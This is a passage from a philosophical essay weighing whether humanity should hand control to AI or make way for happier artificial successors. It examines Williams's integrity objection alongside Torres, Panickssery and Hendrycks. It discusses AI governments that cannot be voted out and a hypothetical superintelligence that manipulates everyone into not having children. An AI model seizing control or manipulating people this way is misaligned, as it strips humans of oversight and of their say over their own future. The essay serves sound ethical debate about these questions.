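Many people who talk about giving way to AI mean something less drastic than extinction. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an AI developer at one of the big laboratories who expects a superintelligence to rule over us permanently and hopes it will be benevolent. The developer would prefer a different outcome, but he is more afraid that everyone will die. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, reports that "handoverism" is a new word for the idea that humanity will or should give AI control of its future, gently and by choice.

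Parekh thinks that more of the leading people in AI hold this view than most of us realize. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word to a wider audience in a post on November 16, 2026. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regard rule by a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes available. Accepting an AI that governs society is a much bigger step than accepting one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Still, AI rule concerns who should make decisions, not whether human beings should continue to exist.

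*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. An extinct species has no control, but a living one can also lose it. The paper adds that control exists at different levels and one group can have it while another does not. Nora might therefore finish her dictionary under an AI government that nobody could vote out. She would have lost her say in how society is run but kept her integrity, as long as the government left her alone. A strictly utilitarian government might instead make her give up the dictionary to teach bookkeeping.

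In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes the process of Going Extinct from the state of Being Extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short, but people disagree about the state that follows.

| | AI kills everyone | Everyone freely decides not to have children |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence views: only the process matters | Very bad | Not bad |
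| Further-loss views: the state is a loss in itself | Very bad, and made worse by what humanity would have gone on to have | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist views: the state is better than our continuing | Usually very bad while it happens, but followed by something better | Good |

Torres holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications. Sidgwick's view is the clearest example of a further-loss view. He saw nothing obviously wrong with celibacy, but thought it would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" if everybody refused to have children.

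Utilitarians like Sidgwick regard extinction as a disaster because an empty world contains no happiness. That gives them no reason to oppose the world Shiller proposes, which would contain more happiness than ours. Some recent writers would not call the result human extinction. Torres points out that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include any descendants with at least comparable moral status, biological or not. People who agree that we must prevent human extinction can therefore disagree about whether to replace *Homo sapiens*.

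All the positions in the table concern how good or bad an outcome would be, so none is based on integrity. The further-loss view closest to Williams's concerns is that humanity would leave important business unfinished. But this view counts the unfinished work as a defect in the outcome, whereas Williams asked whether a person could go on acting from her own commitments.

If an AI killed everyone or sterilized them against their will, we could object on behalf of the victims, including those with few or no projects, without appealing to Williams. Persuasion is a harder case. Torres imagines a superintelligence that convinces everyone to stop having children. If it used good arguments and people were free to reject them, someone with an equivalence view would presumably have no complaint. But the superintelligence would be so much better at arguing than people are that they would find it very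 hard to tell whether it had convinced or manipulated them.

In the remaining case, which is the one Shiller had in mind, people are asked to make way and are free to refuse. The integrity objection might apply here, even though the ordinary objections to killing and coercion don't.

### Would Williams's objection apply?

Williams died in 2003, and neither Shiller nor Torres discusses the integrity objection in these papers, so an argument from integrity against succession must be reconstructed. It might begin with Miriam, who has always wanted children and has planned most of her life around raising them. A strict utilitarian tells her that a human child would be worth 60 units, and that the same resources could support artificial lives worth 450. He has already subtracted 10 units for her disappointment. If she replies that raising children is what her life is about, he can only offer to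 check whether 10 units is the right amount to subtract.

This is recognizably what he said to Nora, and Miriam could make the same complaint. But her case differs from Williams's in several ways.

One difference is who has to decide. Shiller writes about what we should do "as a species", but the species has no procedure for making decisions, so the request has to go to particular people. It isn't clear what Miriam could achieve alone. If she has no child, the food and energy she saves will go to other human beings, unless somebody has arranged to use them for artificial beings. Until such an arrangement exists, a utilitarian has little reason to press her and more reason to approach the engineers and legislators who could bring it about.

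Integrity wouldn't always lead them to refuse. An engineer who has spent thirty years trying to create a worthy successor to humanity has a commitment too, and telling him to stop would mean asking him to give it up. As with Anton, we may have to stop him anyway if his project threatens other people. The objection therefore can't establish that humanity ought to continue. It can only count against a particular way of deciding what Miriam should do.

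Another difference is that the successors don't exist yet. Pedro has a gun and his own intentions, and the rival chemist is eager to start work, but the successors will have no wants until somebody designs them. If a company worked out how to make a life worth 900 units out of the same materials, Miriam's reasons for having a child would become ten times weaker by comparison, even if no such life had been made yet. She would be giving way to a design, whereas Nora had to give way to existing students who wanted to learn bookkeeping.

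This makes the demand on Miriam stranger but her refusal easier to justify. When Nora stays with her dictionary, the students lose something, and when Helen stays in her quartet, children die. If Miriam has a baby, the artificial beings who might have existed instead are not worse off, because they never exist. Scheffler's prerogative compares the agent's loss with other people's losses. If only those who exist at some time can lose anything, Miriam may have her child however small the multiplier is. Total utilitarians would reject this, because they count happiness that never exists as if somebody had been deprived of it.

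Once the successors exist, they can be harmed. Suppose a country has built a billion conscious machines and then has to choose between their electricity and its own hospitals. Its citizens would be in a position like Helen's. People who don't want to face that choice have a good reason to settle the question before anyone builds the machines.

It also matters whether the successors would take over our projects. If Nora trusted them to finish the dictionary, giving them her notes could express her commitment to it, as giving the notes to a younger colleague would. But Miriam can't pass on the project of bringing up her own children. Shiller's argument requires only that the successors live better than we do, not that they continue anything of ours. The objection is therefore stronger against his proposal than against a succession that people join for the sake of what they already care about.

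### Enormous numbers

A utilitarian might say that Miriam's case is more like Jim's than George's because so much is at stake. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot, and he accepted that sufficiently awful consequences could justify almost any kind of act. Torres reports estimates that the universe could hold at least 10^58 digital people. The eight billion people now alive are less than one part in 10^48 of that number.

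But the twenty prisoners in Jim's case were about to die and were begging him to act. If we decline to create successors, nobody dies as a result, and nobody has asked us for anything. A universe with fewer happy beings than it could have had is not an awful consequence in the way a massacre is.

The number is also misleading, because it is how many beings the universe could hold, not how many would be lost if humanity kept a small part of it. A commenter on Nina Panickssery's post *Why I am not a successionist* (2025) proposed a compromise. People with an ordinary idea of a good world, in which their friends and families flourish in biological bodies, would get everything within a billion light years. Impartial transhumanists would get the rest, out to 45 billion. Volume increases with the cube of distance, so the first group would keep only about one part in 91,000. Another commenter thought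 we could reach no further than about 10 billion light years, which would make the share about one part in a thousand. Jim had no option nearly as good as this, because if he refused to kill one prisoner, all twenty would be killed.

Shiller could probably accept such a compromise, since he says we might keep a token number of human beings. A strict utilitarian would find it harder, because a thousandth of 10^58 lives is 10^55 lives, which he can't easily justify giving up so that a few billion people can carry on as they are. He would have to tell human beings that any share they asked to keep, however small, could be put to better use.

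The same arithmetic makes it hard for him to rule out force. If killing everyone alive raised the chance of a full and happy universe by one in 10^40, the expected gain would be 10^18 lives, more than a hundred million times the present population. Shiller avoids this conclusion because his principle asks us only for comparatively small sacrifices, which is a sensible limit but not a utilitarian one.

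### Preferring one's own kind

An impartial utilitarian has no basic reason to prefer human beings to equally happy machines. An asteroid that destroyed all life on earth would also prevent all the happiness that later generations might have had. If machines killed us and then flourished, the utilitarian would count the deaths of everyone alive as a terrible loss, but the happiness that came afterwards might make up for it. He can still oppose replacement if he thinks the machines would feel nothing or would suffer, though better evidence about machines could prove him wrong.

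Panickssery's argument doesn't depend on such doubts. She agrees that a definition of value that required biological human beings would be hard to justify. She opposes succession because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to other people with similar traits. She would not sterilize or kill her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them.

The family comparison is persuasive partly because sterilizing and killing people is wrong no matter whose relatives they are. Suppose her relatives all chose to remain childless and adopted some brilliant strangers. She might be sad that the family line was ending, and it would be unkind to call this a prejudice, but her objection would be much weaker. Only this weaker objection depends on her preference for her own family.

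Panickssery describes the preference as hardwired by biology. One reader replied that he had a hardwired preference for hurting people who vigorously opposed him, and that he worked very hard to sideline it. The reply is fair, because where a preference comes from doesn't show whether we should act on it. Panickssery would do better to say that she has thought about her preference and stands by it, which the reader could not say about his.

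She would accept very gradual improvement if each generation endorsed the next and gave rise to it, as happened over the long evolution from apes to humans. She contrasts this with a story about chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps and take over the planet. She is even inclined to think she could edit her own genes, one at a time, until she became her own remote descendant, provided she could seriously reflect on each step and endorse it.

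This condition is the part of her post closest to Williams, since it requires changes to come from what people themselves care about. Her main argument, however, is about partiality, like the resisters' loyalty to their species in the aliens case. That argument would apply equally to a woman with no commitments, and it would lose its force if people came to love the machines. The reader who sets aside his preference for hurting opponents also said that before accepting a successor, he would want to meet it and feel the joy he feels when he watches a child play. He thought we might one day create beings who deserved more love than we do.

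### Eigenism

The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks comes closer to using Williams's objection against succession. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, cites Williams's 1973 essay when he complains that utilitarianism makes people hold their marriages, children and work too lightly, and later argues that it would have humanity replace itself. His alternative is to weight each being's well-being by how closely that being is connected to the agent:

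S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

Here *w* is a being's well-being, and *c* is the share of the agent's "pattern" that the being carries. The pattern is the information that makes the agent who he is, such as his memories, values and relationships. An egoist sets *c* at 1 for himself and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian sets it at 1 for everyone and so would accept being replaced by anything that produced slightly more well-being. Hendrycks wants something between the two. In the version he prefers, the people who carry a piece of the pattern split the credit for it, so a wife who remembers thirty years of private jokes counts for much more than a stranger who speaks the same language.

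Communities have patterns too. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that turns electricity into euphoria far more intense than any human pleasure. If the euphoria is great enough, a utilitarian has to say yes. Hendrycks compares this to selling out. Someone who abandons his deepest values for money may end up happier, but he has changed so much that the happiness hardly belongs to the person who made the choice. The city would likewise lose its character, and strangers would get the reward. Williams might have liked the comparison, since the person and the city both give up what used to guide their actions.

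The formula protects humanity less than Hendrycks suggests. He considers adding a vast number of barely happy AIs who share only generic knowledge with us. Because they divide the credit for that knowledge, their contribution is limited however many of them there are. They also take some of the credit from happier humans, so the total falls. But it falls only if the AIs are less happy than we are. Shiller's successors would be happier, so the total would rise if they joined us.

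Replacing us would still destroy whatever part of the pattern only we carried. Suppose the successors carried 30 per cent of humanity's pattern. At any one time, the total would then be 30 per cent of their average well-being, compared with 100 per cent of ours if we had continued. Replacement would be an improvement only if they were more than 3.3 times as well off as we are. With lives worth 90 units to our 60, they are only 1.5 times as well off. But if they studied our archives until they carried more than two-thirds of the pattern, replacement would be an improvement even at those levels of well-being. Miriam would again have to wait for the result of a calculation, and it would go against her if the successors learned enough from the archives.

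Hendrycks also describes an optional change to the formula for people whom nobody could replace, such as the last living speaker of a language. With this change, the value of such a person's well-being falls without limit as their well-being approaches zero, so no finite benefit to others could make up for destroying them. This would rule out sacrificing the old people who help Nora with her dictionary, but it would not give them any grandchildren to speak the language with.

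Hendrycks's argument is not quite an integrity argument, because he treats morality as extended self-interest, on which we have reason to care about others in proportion to how much of our pattern they carry. George opposed chemical weapons for the sake of people he would never meet, regardless of how much of his pattern they carried. Hendrycks also cites Williams in support of a parent who saves her own child from a burning building instead of two strangers. He says she is right because the child is so closely connected to her. If she ran in thinking that, Williams would have said she had one thought too many.
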